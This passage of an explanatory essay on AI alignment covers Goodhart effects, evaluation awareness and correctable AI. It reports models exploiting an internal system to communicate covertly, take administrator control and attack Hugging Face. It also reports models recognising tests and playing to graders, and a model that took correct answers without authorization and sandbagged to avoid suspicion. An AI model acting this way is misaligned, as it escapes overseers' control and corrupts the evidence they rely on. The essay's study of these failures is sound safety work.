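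Outside an experiment, there may be no gold score at all, and human judges can miss the damage, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found.

Repairs can also be too narrow. Rogero describes how OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and they soon began attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had fixed the specific flaws, but training had probably already strengthened the models' tendency to look for such flaws. Beigi and colleagues saw something similar on a much smaller scale, when a model that had stopped hacking quickly went back to it.

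### When the system influences the judgement

Developers can correct an AI only if they can tell how it behaves when nobody is checking. OpenAI warns that if a model behaves well mainly because it believes someone is monitoring it, it will behave well only when it believes this. Safety tests would then produce good results without showing how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is monitoring it.

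More training may not correct a wrong goal if the model can correctly predict what the grader will reward. The usual remedy is to add examples where the wrong goal leads to different behavior from the right one, but such a model will earn full reward on those examples too, so training has nothing to penalize. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that safety training generalized less well when a model was more aware of its graders.

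This also weakens Belrose and Pope's point about repeated testing. Resetting a model's memory doesn't stop it from recognizing a test. When Højmark and colleagues put the conflict between grader and user directly in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote what the user wanted. In a selected transcript, another model said it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly to avoid this problem, but they are unsure whether the method will work on models capable enough to notice that their beliefs have been altered.

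A model can also manipulate the evidence its overseers see. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

### An AI that wants correction

Developers could instead try to build an AI that treats its current values as an estimate and learns from people's objections. *Goodhart's Curse* describes how this could fail. Suppose developers define human values as whatever a human brain wants most. While the AI knows little about brains, a shout of "stop!" helps it learn what people want. Later it scans a brain, concludes that people want heroin most, and has nothing more to learn from their protests. The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI's uncertainty had kept the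 error from doing harm.

An invented example shows how small a change in confidence this might take. An AI has a plan worth 10 if people would approve and −100 if they would object. Asking first subtracts 1 either way, so it is worthwhile only if the AI thinks the chance of an objection is above 1%. An AI that is wrongly 99.5% sure of approval will go ahead without asking. Making the AI permanently uncertain about its goal may not work either. Yudkowsky points out that if nothing can reduce the uncertainty, the AI can't learn anything from being told "stop!"

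He thinks limiting optimization is a more direct approach. An AI might settle for a plan that is good enough, or stay close to plans that people have already approved. The KL penalty is a simple version of the second idea. Marklund and colleagues likewise conclude that avoiding catastrophe means limiting the capability of an AI that has a fixed objective based on outcomes.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and argues that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization because developers can't locate the breaking point in advance. "Can't" is too strong for controlled experiments, where gold scores allowed some accurate short-range forecasts. The claim is more convincing without gold scores, but if it is true, the limit is also hard to set. Developers would have to leave a wide margin, giving up benefits that might have been safe, and would have no direct way to check that the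 margin was wide enough.
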